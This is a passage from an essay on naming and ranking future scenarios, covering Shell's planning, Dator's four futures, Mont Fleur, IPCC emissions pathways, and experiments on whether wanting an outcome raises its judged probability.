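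Wack had already tried one, at Shell's French company around 1970, and found that it didn't help with decisions. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce. The other was whether France would liberalise its oil rules, which favoured national companies and severely limited Shell's market share.

No corner of this grid has a name that praises or condemns it, but which corner is best depends on who is judging. Gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil, so Shell's best corner was presumably scarce gas and liberal rules, and its worst was plentiful gas and unchanged rules. A French national oil company would also have wanted scarce gas, but with unchanged rules. A household that wanted cheap heating would probably have preferred plentiful gas and the competition that liberal rules would allow.

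If someone prefers one end of each axis whatever happens on the other axis, the corner that combines the two preferred ends is their best case and the opposite corner is their worst. The other two corners then look like middling futures, which again tempts people to plan for the middle. For example, if a grid of AI futures has the axes "safety research succeeds or fails" and "governments cooperate or fight", nearly every reader will pick the same best corner, however carefully the author names the four scenarios.

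An author can reduce this problem by choosing axes where people disagree about which end is better, such as fast or slow progress and few or many developers. Many readers will also say that their view of speed depends on who is in control. They can still rank the corners, but the ranking then depends more on their own values than on the author's choice of axes.

### Names and preferences in Shell's own scenarios

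Wack later regretted that his six scenarios of 1972 had no proper names "to convey the essence of what drives each scenario". By that standard, a name should describe a scenario's causes without indicating whether the result is welcome. Shell's later names meet this standard to varying degrees.

| Year | Names | Does the name rank the future? |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Carter Miracle, Convalescence, Relapse | Yes, from miracle cure to renewed illness |
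| 1989 | Global Mercantilism, Sustainable World | Partly, since few people oppose sustainability |
| 1995 | Just Do It!, Da Wo (Chinese for "Big Me") | Not obviously |
| 2001 | Business Class, Prism | Not obviously |
| 2008 | Scramble, Blueprints | Yes, by contrasting panic with planning |
| 2013 | Mountains, Oceans | No |
| 2025 | Surge, Archipelagos, Horizon | Slightly |

A scenario can have a neutral name and still describe a future that readers judge good or bad. In Wilkinson and Kupers's summary, greenhouse gas emissions cause dramatic climate change in Oceans, while governments help to moderate emissions in Mountains. Most readers who care about the climate will immediately rank Mountains above Oceans.

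In 2008 Shell itself ranked its Blueprints scenario above Scramble. In Scramble, governments focus narrowly on their own energy supplies and don't prepare for wider shortages until it is too late. In Blueprints, coalitions of interests speed up regulation and lower-carbon technology. According to Shell's history, the company almost always refrains from commenting on which future would be better for the world, but it publicly supported the basic outcomes of Blueprints. *Shell officials outline routes to world's energy future*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that chief executive Jeroen van der Veer called the Blueprints approach difficult but preferable to the alternative. Shell gave sustainability as its standard and said that it had the wider world in mind as well as business. Critics might doubt Shell's sincerity, but they could argue with its preference because the company had stated it.

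Shell built its 2018 Sky scenario by working backward from the climate goal of the Paris Agreement. Sky is therefore a normative scenario, whereas Mountains and Oceans were exploratory.

Shell now publishes exploratory and normative scenarios in one set. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) adds AI to the scenarios. In Surge, AI raises productivity and sets off a new wave of economic growth. In Archipelagos, worries about resources, borders and trade hamper technological development. Horizon "takes a normative approach" to what the world would need to do to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Shell's *Energy statistics* (2025), a blog post published the week after the scenarios, describes Surge and Archipelagos as exploratory. Shell's *Four trends set to shape Europe's industrial energy future* adds that the scenarios are not forecasts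 and do not express the company's strategy or business plan.

This labelling is better than most because a reader can tell which scenario starts from a goal, and that Shell isn't promising to pursue it. But a company blog post, Shell (2026), says that Archipelagos, with its tensions and trade friction, "offers a warning", which turns an exploratory scenario into a bad one. The concern was probably about the climate, since the post goes on to discuss temperatures. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) later raised the warming in Archipelagos from 2.2°C to 2.5°C by 2100. But someone who wants their country to depend less on foreign suppliers might like a good deal about Archipelagos.

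The same post describes Horizon as a "reference case" for meeting the Paris goal. In energy modelling, that phrase often means what analysts expect to happen if policies don't change, which is nearly the opposite of Horizon. The post also says the question is how soon society will reach net zero, not whether it can, which sounds very much like a forecast.

Surge shows how a scenario's ranking can become stronger as other people retell it. The slides in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2025) subtitle it "Security through growth" and describe governments giving way on hardware and data security because the economic benefits meet more immediate needs. Someone who puts data security first would be unlikely to choose this future. The shipping news site SAFETY4SEA nevertheless introduced Surge as "the most positive outlook in terms of economic growth" in *Shell unveils 2025 energy security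 scenarios* (2025). The phrase "in terms of economic growth" helpfully names the standard, but it is also what the next person to summarise the article is most likely to cut, leaving only "the most positive outlook".

### A corporate view of the future

The historian Jenny Andersson has criticised Shell's scenarios as a way of promoting a corporate view of the world. If she is right, a scenario could favour somebody's interests even if its author never called any future good or bad. The author's choice of which changes to discuss and who counts as an actor would be enough.

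People who worked on the scenarios have supplied a fair amount of evidence for this charge. After the 1972 presentation, Shell's management decided to informally advise the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption. Wack concluded from those talks that governments would react only after the event, and added that his team "hadn't yet learned how to affect governmental microcosms". "Microcosm" was his word for a decision-maker's mental model, so he evidently hoped to influence how governments thought, as he was doing with Shell's managers. According to Shell's history, he also presented the scenarios to the British prime minister, Edward Heath, and to the US State Department.

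Later planners were just as frank. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Shell has used scenarios to gain privileged conversations with governments and resource owners. It developed scenarios for state oil companies in Brunei, Kuwait, Nigeria and Oman, among others. Since 1992 it has published shorter versions of its global scenarios, but only after it has had time to gain an advantage from the full ones. A team member who spent a year building scenarios with the Chinese government said the work gave insights into the government's thinking that a businessperson would never get across a negotiating table.

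The defence is that the scenarios challenged Shell's views at least as often as they promoted them. Wilkinson and Kupers argue that nobody has to be for or against a story, so executives can use one to discuss things they would otherwise fight over. The scenarios included facts that the company didn't like, such as the oil exporters' power over prices. Wack also took the exporters' side seriously, and wrote of Iran's interest in higher prices, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." Work on sustainability that began in the mid-1980s eventually shaped opinion across the group, and Shell's 1998 sustainability report was among the first acknowledgements of climate change by a large energy company.

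Both descriptions can be true because they concern different audiences. A scenario that upset Shell's exploration managers could still help Shell in a minister's office, where officials would be discussing the future of energy in terms an oil company had chosen. The defence shows that the planners weren't flattering their employer, but not that a government would have picked the same uncertainties. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both used to work for Shell, say little about that.

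### Dator's four futures

Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii went further than Shell in refusing to rank futures. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), he recalls that he started out looking for the one true future that good data would let him predict. He kept finding incompatible predictions that all made sense on their own premises, so he began collecting images of the future instead, from company plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. He eventually sorted them all into four groups.

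Continued growth is the official view of nearly every modern government. Collapse can come from war, disease, environmental damage or many other causes. In a disciplined society, people organise life around an overarching set of values, often traditional or religious ones. In a transformation, new forms of life replace present ones, through either technology or a change of spirit.

Dator says that each of the four futures has good and bad features, and that there is no best-case or worst-case scenario. Even collapse would have winners, since some people would welcome the end of the "economic rat-race" and a simpler life. *A Methodological Interlude*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future, quotes a 1998 article in which he says that he has his own vision of a transformational society. He tries to keep it out of his teaching, where he considers terms like "best case" irrelevant.

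The observation that every future has some good features usefully corrects the habit of treating growth as good and everything else as failure, but it doesn't show that no future is better overall. A house fire may be good for local builders and still be bad overall. Dator's collapse category also includes human extinction, which would leave no human winners, so the claim that collapse has winners is true only of the milder collapses.

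His workshops are more careful than this slogan. Participants discuss the past, the present and what may be new in the coming decades before entering one of the four futures. They are told not to argue about whether it will happen or whether they like it: "This is your life. Love it, because you can't leave it." After working out what people would do all day and which of today's problems would be gone, they judge separately how probable this future is and how close it comes to the one they prefer. They then list five things to do now to bring about its desirable aspects, and five to prevent the undesirable ones. They design a preferred future of their own only later.

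Asking the two questions separately lets a group answer "likely and awful" or "wonderful but very unlikely", distinctions that a single label such as "optimistic" would blur. One weakness of the design is that participants have just been instructed to spend time looking for positive ways to respond to their future, which may well raise their opinion of it. A facilitator could check for this by also asking the questions before the exercise.

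In August 2011 Dator's centre ran a two-day version for the state government, which wanted policies on climate change. The participants included state and county planners, scientists, conservationists and an insurance executive. Each group entered one of four versions of Hawaii in 2060. According to the Hawaii Office of Planning, the organisers identified the scenarios by number rather than theme, so the participants didn't see headings like "Collapse".

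The scenarios' content shows why it was sensible to leave out their names. In Continued Growth, an ultra-rich population controls most of Hawaii's politics and economy. Collapse includes food shortages and more environmental disasters, but also more community-based government and a return to traditional ways. Someone who had seen the names first might have expected good news from the first and only bad news from the second. The organisers then looked for points that the groups in all four futures agreed on, and turned those into policy recommendations. Since every group got numbers instead of names, nobody can tell from the exercise how much difference this made. Numbers are also hard to remember, which would matter more in a published report than in a two-day meeting.

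### Are the four futures equally probable?

Dator also says that there is no most likely scenario, because in the long run all four generic futures "have equal probabilities of happening", a point he calls very important. If the four cover everything that can happen and don't overlap, this is a forecast that each has a probability of exactly 25%, which is a much stronger claim than most forecasters would make about the distant future.

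The number depends on Dator's choice of categories. In the 1998 article he divided transformation into a "high tech" and a "high spirit" kind. Had he counted those as separate futures, there would be five, each with a probability of 20%, and transformation as a whole would have 40%, though only the classification would have changed. Philosophers recognise this as a standard problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Dator also sorted the images that people have of the future, not events, and the ease with which those images fall into four groups is no evidence of how often each kind of future comes about.

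The phrase "in the long run" causes another difficulty. Over several centuries a society might grow, collapse, recover under strict discipline and then transform itself. All four futures would have happened, so each could have a probability close to 100%. If Dator means the state of the world at one particular date, he needs to say which date. His workshops look 20 to 50 years ahead.

The claim also makes it pointless for Dator to ask in his workshops how probable a future is, since the correct answer would always be 25%, which is presumably not the answer he wants.

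He needs only the weaker advice he draws from the claim, which is to consider all four futures "in equal measure and sincerity". Futures can deserve equal attention without being equally probable. A 5% chance of collapse might deserve more of a government's time than a 60% chance of ordinary growth, because the government already has plans for growth. Shell's history makes a similar but milder claim when it describes scenarios as "equally plausible futures". "Plausible" can mean good enough to take seriously, and two futures can both meet that standard even if one is ten times as likely as the other.

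### Whose future is it?

Dator treats each person's preferences as something to bring out and compare. Sohail Inayatullah and Ziauddin Sardar, of a more critical school of futures studies, ask whose future is being presented as everyone's. Wack's three miracles illustrate this school's concern. For managers in London and The Hague, plenty of cheap oil was how the world was supposed to go on. In that picture, the producing countries were suppliers with no plans of their own for the oil.

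In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright turn a similar concern into a procedure by asking four questions, taken from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, about every scenario in a set. Where are we going? Is this desirable? What should be done? Who gains and who loses, and by which mechanisms of power? The last question makes it hard to label a future "good" without saying for whom. For a future full of cheap AI labour, the team would also have to explain what gives company owners the power to decide for their staff.

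Cairns and Wright also ask whose definition of good should prevail. They reject the view that all values are equal and aim at a "greater good" for the community that the issue directly affects. They accept that other groups may not consider the result good. This choice is also a value judgment, and it is not obviously correct. For example, a new power station directly affects the people who live next to it, but the people who need its electricity may live far away. Still, Cairns and Wright say openly whom they favour, so readers can object.

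There is little evidence that such procedures change anything. Cairns and Wright admit that the earlier version of their method, which added the four questions, remains conceptual, with no empirical evidence that it works. They also cite a review of 23 projects that built scenarios with local people, which found effects lasting more than a year in only two. The four questions are a good way to find out what a label omits, but a team that asks them shouldn't expect powerful people to give way because of them.

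### Mont Fleur and deliberately evaluative names

The best case for names that openly judge a future comes from South Africa. In the last years of apartheid, political and economic leaders from different sides met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, in workshops run by people with experience of Shell's method. In 1992 they published four scenarios for the country's transition, three of them with insulting names. In Ostrich, the white government keeps its head in the sand and avoids a real settlement. In Lame Duck, a weak transitional government drags on and can't act decisively. In Icarus, named after the boy in Greek myth who flew too close to the sun, a popular new government spends more than the economy can bear, and crashes. In Flight of the Flamingos, everyone rises slowly and together.

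These names are clearly not neutral, but the group was trying to influence an ongoing negotiation, and it wanted South Africans to avoid three of the futures and choose the fourth. A neutral name such as "high early public spending" would have hidden that purpose. The ranking also came from people who had been on opposing sides, which gave it more authority than one company's or one author's preference. The names were memorable too, and Spaniol and Rowland report that they kept appearing in the South African media for years. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the scenarios helped focus both the African National Congress and F. W. de Klerk's government on economic development.

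Icarus is the most questionable of the names because it contains a forecast as well as a judgment. The boy in the myth always falls, so a scenario called Icarus cannot be one in which rapid public spending works. A South African who favoured rapid redistribution, and thought the economy could stand it, would not find that future in the set. The economic forecast may have been right, but the name gives the outcome before readers have seen any evidence, and a critic in the tradition of Inayatullah and Sardar would want to know who gained from deciding it in advance.

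Other authors have given scenarios openly evaluative names without negotiating them first. Resilience's *Journey to Earthland* sorts the world's possible futures into three broad channels, one of which is "Barbarization", and expresses the hope that rich visions will help in "drawing history toward desirable outcomes". It is open about its purpose, much as *AI 2040* is, but readers have only the author's word that they should share its ranking.

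It is uncertain how much good Mont Fleur did in the long run. Cairns and Wright doubt that it brought lasting benefits to most South Africans, citing the country's declining position in an international corruption index and its 105th place out of 156 in a UN happiness report. These figures are weak evidence about the scenarios' effect, because much else happened in South Africa over the following 25 years and nobody knows how the country would have fared without the scenarios. There is also no way to separate the effect of the names from that of the meetings, in which former enemies spent days working out together what might happen next.

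## Neutral names in climate scenarios

The organisers of the Hawaii workshop hid the names of four scenarios for two days. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried something similar for the whole field of climate research. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* groups 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 into four families, coded A1, A2, B1 and B2. Climate modellers need such scenarios because future warming depends on emissions, which depend on population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC declined to call any scenario better or more likely than the others.

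### What the IPCC left out

Each family has a storyline, a short account of how the world changes over the century. In A1, economies grow very fast, new technology spreads quickly and poor regions catch up with rich ones. In A2, regions develop separately, population grows a lot and technology changes slowly. B1 is as global as A1 but puts more weight on the environment, and in B2 people look for local solutions. No storyline includes new climate policies, because the IPCC's terms of reference ruled those out.

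The IPCC wrote in its summary for policymakers that "no judgment is offered in this report as to the preference" for any scenario. It added that the scenarios had no assigned probabilities and should not be read as policy recommendations.

According to the IPCC, the writing team tried many times to find "a short and snappy title" for each storyline, but no title captured the mixture of characteristics. The team also wanted to avoid overemphasising a storyline's "positive" or "negative" features. Only the second reason concerns values. The first is a practical doubt about Wack's advice that a name should convey what drives a scenario, because two words may be too few to convey what drives a century of world history.

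The team was just as careful about the two dimensions that separate the families. The IPCC offered "more global or more regional" and "more economic or more environmental" because not everyone considers the more obvious names, "globalization" and "sustainability", value-free. Many of the team still resisted such a simple classification. One flattering word remained in the names of the three groups within the A1 family, which are fossil-intensive (A1FI), mainly non-fossil (A1T) and "balanced" (A1B). "Balanced" refers to the mix of energy sources, but it also makes that future sound desirable.

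Readers can still rank the contents of these scenarios, as they can with Shell's Mountains and Oceans. B1 combines high economic growth with low energy use, while A2 has medium growth and slow technological change, and most people would probably rather live in B1. The IPCC said it did not mean to present A2 as good or bad, and listed cultural pluralism among its attractions, much as Dator finds something good in every future. It also conceded that "no scenarios are value free". But a reader who prefers B1 has reached that view from the description rather than the name, and can say which part of the description matters.

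Neutral naming was easier because the IPCC had left out the worst futures. Other authors had written scenarios with names like "Barbarization", "New World Disorder" and "A Passive Mean World". The IPCC excluded them, reasoning that a collapsing world might emit little and would have more immediate problems than greenhouse gases. That makes sense in a study of emissions, but a reader who took the four families as the full range of possible futures would be too optimistic, and the codes don't show that the worst futures are missing.

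### Users supply the missing probabilities

The IPCC already had evidence that a neutral name doesn't stop people from inferring how likely a scenario is. Its previous set, from 1992, had six scenarios with codes such as IS92a. A 1995 review told analysts to use all six, yet numerous studies used IS92a alone as their reference. IS92a was in the middle of the set for global carbon dioxide emissions, but the IPCC pointed out that this didn't make it the most likely scenario and that some of its regional assumptions weren't in the middle.

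Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to the new practice of presenting scenarios without probabilities. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of this position, experts should judge how likely the futures are, because otherwise decision-makers will assign probabilities themselves, without the established techniques for controlling bias.

*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, reviewed the dispute and found that many users had assumed the probabilities they needed, as Schneider had predicted. They did this by counting scenarios or by spreading probability evenly over the whole range of emissions.

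As with Dator's four futures, the probabilities depend on what one counts as equally likely. The A1 family gets 42.5% if one counts scenarios (17 of 40), 50% if one counts the groups that the IPCC highlighted (three of six), and 25% if one counts families (one of four). The answer partly reflects how many variations the modelling teams chose to run, which has nothing to do with how the world economy will develop.

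The difference matters for judging the risk of severe warming. *The Case for Climate Change Action* (Schneider, 2003), testimony to the US Senate, combined two scenarios, A1FI and A1T, with three estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One study had put the chance of a sensitivity below 1.1°C at 10%, below 2.0°C at 50% and below 6.8°C at 90%. Schneider used 3.5°C of warming as an illustrative threshold for danger. With A1FI emissions, warming passed this threshold before 2100 under both the middle and the high sensitivity. With A1T emissions, it passed the threshold under the high sensitivity, at around 2040.

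He couldn't turn these curves into an overall chance of crossing the threshold, because he had no probabilities for the emissions. In an invented example, the chance is 60% with high emissions and 15% with low ones. If high emissions have a probability of 20%, the overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15%, or 24%. If they have a probability of 80%, it is 51%. A senator who hears only that both scenarios are possible can't tell these two situations apart.

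### The case for leaving probabilities out

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the 2000 scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature* the same year. According to the IPCC, they held that climate change involves "deep uncertainty", so probabilities drawn from experts may misrepresent what people know.

Three years later, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) set out a fuller argument in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They call uncertainty deep when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are or which values to use when ranking the results. They fear that a government that trusts an expert's numbers may prepare too narrowly. They also expect decision-makers to believe whichever probabilities fit their own values and priorities.

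This last fear is close to Schneider's. He expected users to invent probabilities if experts gave none, while Lempert and colleagues expected users to pick the experts they liked. Both seem likely, but an expert's published estimate at least comes with reasons that others can challenge.

Their alternative is to start from a policy and search for the futures in which it fails. Imagine that a port can build a wall for $10 million, which would prevent $50 million of damage if the sea rises a lot and would otherwise be useless. On average, the wall pays for itself if the probability of a large rise is above 20%. The port's managers don't need to know whether the probability is 40% or 70%, and experts who disagree about that can still support building the wall.

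This is good advice, and it greatly reduces how much anyone needs to know about likelihood. But the managers still have to decide whether the probability is above or below 20%, and scenarios without probabilities don't help them do that. Lempert and colleagues accept that some probabilities matter. They want analysts to report the few that would change the decision, and to do so at the end of the work instead of the beginning.

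Probabilities are also easier to interpret for quantities than for storylines. A storyline such as A2 has no clear boundaries, so it is hard to say what a 15% chance of A2 would mean. But one can ask precisely how likely emissions in 2100 are to exceed 30 billion tonnes of carbon, the figure in the main A2 scenario, or to fall below 5.2 billion, the figure in B1. *Global-Change Scenarios* finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, and weakest for complicated stories. Most users of the IPCC's set took the emissions figures and ignored the stories. The organisers defended the six main scenarios as "equally sound" and denied that this meant "equally likely", but never explained what they meant by "sound".

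Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, later asked experts to compare pairs of emission ranges for 2100 and judge which was more probable. The experts differed widely, but they clearly didn't consider all the ranges equally likely. Ho and colleagues admit that groupthink and a poor grasp of long-term processes may have affected the answers, and nobody yet knows how accurate the resulting probabilities are.

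### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate modellers adopted a new set of scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways, with even plainer names. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that human influences would trap in the climate system by 2100. Scientists, officials and journalists soon began calling it "business as usual".

The phrase "business as usual" is neutral about whether a future is good or bad, but it strongly suggests that the future is likely. To most people, it means what happens if nobody intervenes. Modellers often mean something narrower, a future without new climate policies. In some of the many such futures, emissions stay well below those in RCP8.5 because solar power gets cheap or economies grow slowly. An author can therefore call RCP8.5 "a business-as-usual scenario" in the narrow sense, and readers will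 think the world is heading there. The IPCC had tried to prevent this misunderstanding in 2000 by stating that its set of scenarios had no "business-as-usual" scenario.

In *Emissions*, a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The worst case, RCP8.5, leads to almost 5°C of warming by 2100, while they thought policies already in place pointed to about 3°C. To reach RCP8.5, the world would have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. They considered this highly unlikely. They also thought coal use had probably peaked in 2013. It has since exceeded that level, but only slightly.

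Hausfather and Peters objected to using RCP8.5 as a baseline, because a policy looks more effective when analysts compare it with 5°C of warming than with 3°C. They also worried that people who think 5°C is the default will give up. They didn't want to abolish RCP8.5, which is useful for studying extreme risks. They wanted experts to state how likely the different pathways are, as Schneider had asked nearly twenty years earlier.

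The climate scientist Michael Mann responded the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), contrasting their 3°C with the 3–5°C usually cited from past IPCC projections. The two sides can agree about coal and still disagree about warming, because warming also depends on how sensitive the climate is. In Schneider's curves, even the cleaner scenario became dangerous when the sensitivity was high. RCP8.5's emissions may well be very unlikely, but 5°C of warming isn't necessarily as unlikely.

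Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues offered a different defence later in 2020. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. That is a fair reason to use the pathway for the next few decades, but weak evidence about 2100. Schneider had already noted that A1FI and A1T have similar emissions for several decades and separate only after 2050, so a good match over fifteen years doesn't show which of two such paths the world is on.

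Some critics revived Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument, warning that a single set of best-estimate probabilities would give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. In *BAU wow wow*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020) was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but found the point "just not very substantive". He is right for modellers who know what RCP8.5 assumes, but the label matters more to a city engineer who knows the pathway only as "business as usual" and has to decide how high to build a bridge.

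The name RCP8.5 is about as neutral as a name can be, and it didn't cause the trouble. Neutral names stop authors from ranking futures by accident. But if authors give no probabilities, users will look for them elsewhere and may infer them from a nickname or from a scenario's position in the middle of the set. The same is likely to happen with AI scenarios that are numbered from 1 to 5 and published without probabilities.

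### From roads to plain quantities

The next set of storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), went back to vivid titles.

| Pathway | Title | What the title suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability: Taking the green road | A good future |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | A typical future, perhaps the likeliest |
| SSP3 | Regional rivalry: A rocky road | A bad future |
| SSP4 | Inequality: A road divided | A bad future for many people |
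| SSP5 | Fossil-fuelled development: Taking the highway | A fast future, good or bad depending on the reader |

The titles reflect the two axes on which the designers arranged the scenarios: how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. Both are easy in SSP1 and hard in SSP3, so the grid has a best and a worst corner whatever the scenarios are called. But this ranking only considers the difficulty of dealing with climate change. Incomes grow fastest in SSP5 ("Taking the highway"), so someone who puts growth first might prefer it. SSP2 has the same problem as IS92a, and its title, "Middle of the road", encourages it.

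In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC again mostly used codes, such as SSP5-8.5, alongside plain descriptions from "very low" to "very high" emissions. It also reported that the likelihood of scenarios such as SSP5-8.5 was considered low, given developments in the energy sector. This probability was only verbal, but it gave readers an indication of likelihood, which the codes of 2000 had not.

For the newest generation of climate models, the international project that designs the shared scenarios has chosen names such as High, Medium, Low and Very Low. A 2025 draft also included "Very Low after High Overshoot", an awkward name, but one from which readers can learn that temperatures go well above the target before coming back down. These names describe a quantity, and readers can decide for themselves how bad high emissions are. The designers also judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become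 implausible, so they set emissions lower in the new High scenario.

The drawback is that the names put the scenarios on a single scale that includes a Medium, which Wack warned against. The designers intend Medium to represent roughly what happens if current policies continue, but they don't give it a probability. A planner who treats it as the most likely future is still guessing, though with better reason than the people who relied on IS92a.

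## Experiments on whether liking an outcome changes its judged probability

Climate planners who had no probabilities inferred them from whatever was available, such as a scenario's place in the middle of a set. An evaluative label might influence readers in a similar way. Calling a scenario "best case" could make it seem more likely or less likely. It could also make the scenario seem better than its description warrants, or lead readers to spend more time on it than on the others. These effects are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same behaviour. A minister who prepares only for the "optimistic" scenario may think it probable, may like the sound of it, or may not have read the others. A published probability would help a minister who has misjudged the odds, but not one who hasn't read the other scenarios.

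Psychologists have tested related effects with playing cards, college assignments and sales of mobile phones. Some of the results probably carry over to AI scenarios, but others depend on features of the experiments that AI scenarios lack.

### Wanting a card to come up

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. This causal link is hard to establish. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures don't show that hopes cause expectations. What voters know about a candidate can shape both, and some voters come to prefer whoever seems likely to win. Similarly, an engineer may join an AI company because she already expects its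 technology to succeed. She will then both want and expect success, even if wanting it has no effect on her judgment.

Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers decided which outcome people would want and people had no real control over the result. They found 17 reports. The oldest method comes from a 1951 experiment in which Marks showed children packs of cards and told them what share of each pack had pictures. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Undergraduates who did the same task two years later showed a much smaller gap, with 61% expecting the marked card when it was good for them and 48% when it was bad.

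The average results depend heavily on what the researchers asked for:

| What participants gave | Type of event | Samples | Participants | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction of which outcome would occur | Games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| A probability or confidence rating | Games of chance | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| A probability | Mostly contests between people | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |

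The odds ratio compares the odds that someone predicts an outcome when it is desirable with the odds when it is undesirable. If half the participants predict a card that would cost them money, an odds ratio of 2.26 means that about 69% predict it when it would win them money. The other measure, g, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average for predictions leaves out the children in Marks's study, whose odds ratio of 15.9 was far above everyone else's.

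People who wanted a card to come up were much more likely to predict it, but they didn't give it a higher probability. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* explains this as biased guessing. People are often realistic about the odds, but when a prediction is more or less arbitrary, they guess the outcome they want. If half the cards in a pack are pictures, "picture" and "no picture" are equally good guesses, so a participant may as well pick the one they want. In the experiments, the effect did tend to be largest when half the cards were pictures, though the differences between packs weren't statistically significant.

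This is a good reason to ask AI forecasters for percentages. A forecaster who thinks AI is as likely as not to automate drug research by 2030, but has to answer yes or no, may pick the answer she hopes for, and it will look like a firm belief. If she is asked for a percentage, she can say 50%.

Hopes may still affect judged probabilities. The participants knew what share of the pack had pictures and could repeat it. Nobody can look up the share of possible worlds in which AI automates drug research, so a forecaster has to use judgment, which hopes can influence more easily.

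### Contests, darts and a little evidence

Experiments on contests are closer to AI forecasting because participants had no known percentage to copy. In two of them, the researcher randomly assigned people to teams for a dart game. Participants rated their own team's chance of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. In another experiment, participants would win $15 if a particular person won a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize affected the estimates of participants who had learned that the contestant they were judging had won the first round, but not of those who had seen nothing of the contest. A little evidence may have helped them justify the conclusion they wanted. AI forecasters have plenty of such evidence, since new results that someone can read as confirmation appear nearly every month.

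The average effect of 0.20 is small. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the effect is 4 points. Forecasters usually disagree by much more than that, but it could still matter near a threshold. For the port whose wall pays for itself above a 20% chance of a large rise in sea level, a shift from 18% to 22% would reverse the decision.

The average is also uncertain. The individual effects ranged from −0.21 to 1.30, and Krizan and Windschitl had to leave out two experiments whose published reports lacked the necessary figures. Neither experiment found a significant effect, so including them would probably have lowered the average. In one, the prize depended on whether the Dow Jones index moved by at least 20 points in a week, and participants' hopes had no systematic effect on their estimates. The researchers had also offered $20 for the most accurate estimate,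 which may have limited wishful thinking.

Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people generally restrain their hopes when they know that events will prove them right or wrong. If so, the bias could be larger for long-range AI scenarios than for darts, because a participant learns within minutes that she overrated her team, while a writer who overrates a pleasant future for 2050 may not find out for decades. Krizan and Windschitl's review doesn't test this, however, and rewards for accuracy made little difference in the games of chance.

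The experiments excluded outcomes that people can control, because wanting such an outcome can make it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win may train harder and so be more likely to win. Similarly, the head of an AI company who hopes for safe AI and pays for a large safety team may have grounds for expecting it. Hoping for safe AI gives no such grounds to a reader who can't influence any AI company.

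### Hopes in expert panels

Students betting on cards differ from professional forecasters, so evidence from expert surveys is useful. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, usually anonymously, and sees a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The panellists gave desirable developments higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable developments lower ones. The gap shrank over the rounds but didn't always disappear.

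Nobody assigned these experts their hopes at random, so this evidence has the same problem as the election evidence. Experts may come to like developments that they expect, and a survey may happen to include good developments that really are more likely than the bad ones. The shrinking gap is some evidence of bias, because the developments were no more or less desirable by the last round. But people in a Delphi study tend to move towards the group's average anyway, which could shrink many kinds of difference.

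Ecken and colleagues propose a check, run after the survey, that estimates how far desirability has affected the panel's probabilities. They intend the result to accompany the usual figures, which seems wiser than replacing them with corrected ones. Suppose the experts who want an AI treaty give it a 60% chance, and those who don't care either way give it 45%. The 15-point difference might be wishful thinking. But the people who want the treaty may include diplomats who know how the negotiations are going, in which case subtracting the difference would discard the panel's best information.

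Ecken and colleagues are most worried about panels whose members share a strong hope. If half the panel wants fast AI progress and half dreads it, their biases may roughly cancel in the average. If everyone wants it, a larger panel makes the estimate look more reliable without reducing the bias.

### How bad outcomes change the meaning of "unlikely"

Many scenario reports express likelihood in words, as the IPCC did when it reported that the likelihood of SSP5-8.5 was considered low. Readers have to turn these words into rough probabilities, and how good or bad the outcome is can affect the probability they infer. In a 1992 experiment by Cohen and Wallsten, which Krizan and Windschitl describe, participants interpreted a phrase, such as "likely", that another person had used to describe the chance of a spinner landing on white. Most inferred a higher probability when white would win them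 money than when it would lose them money.

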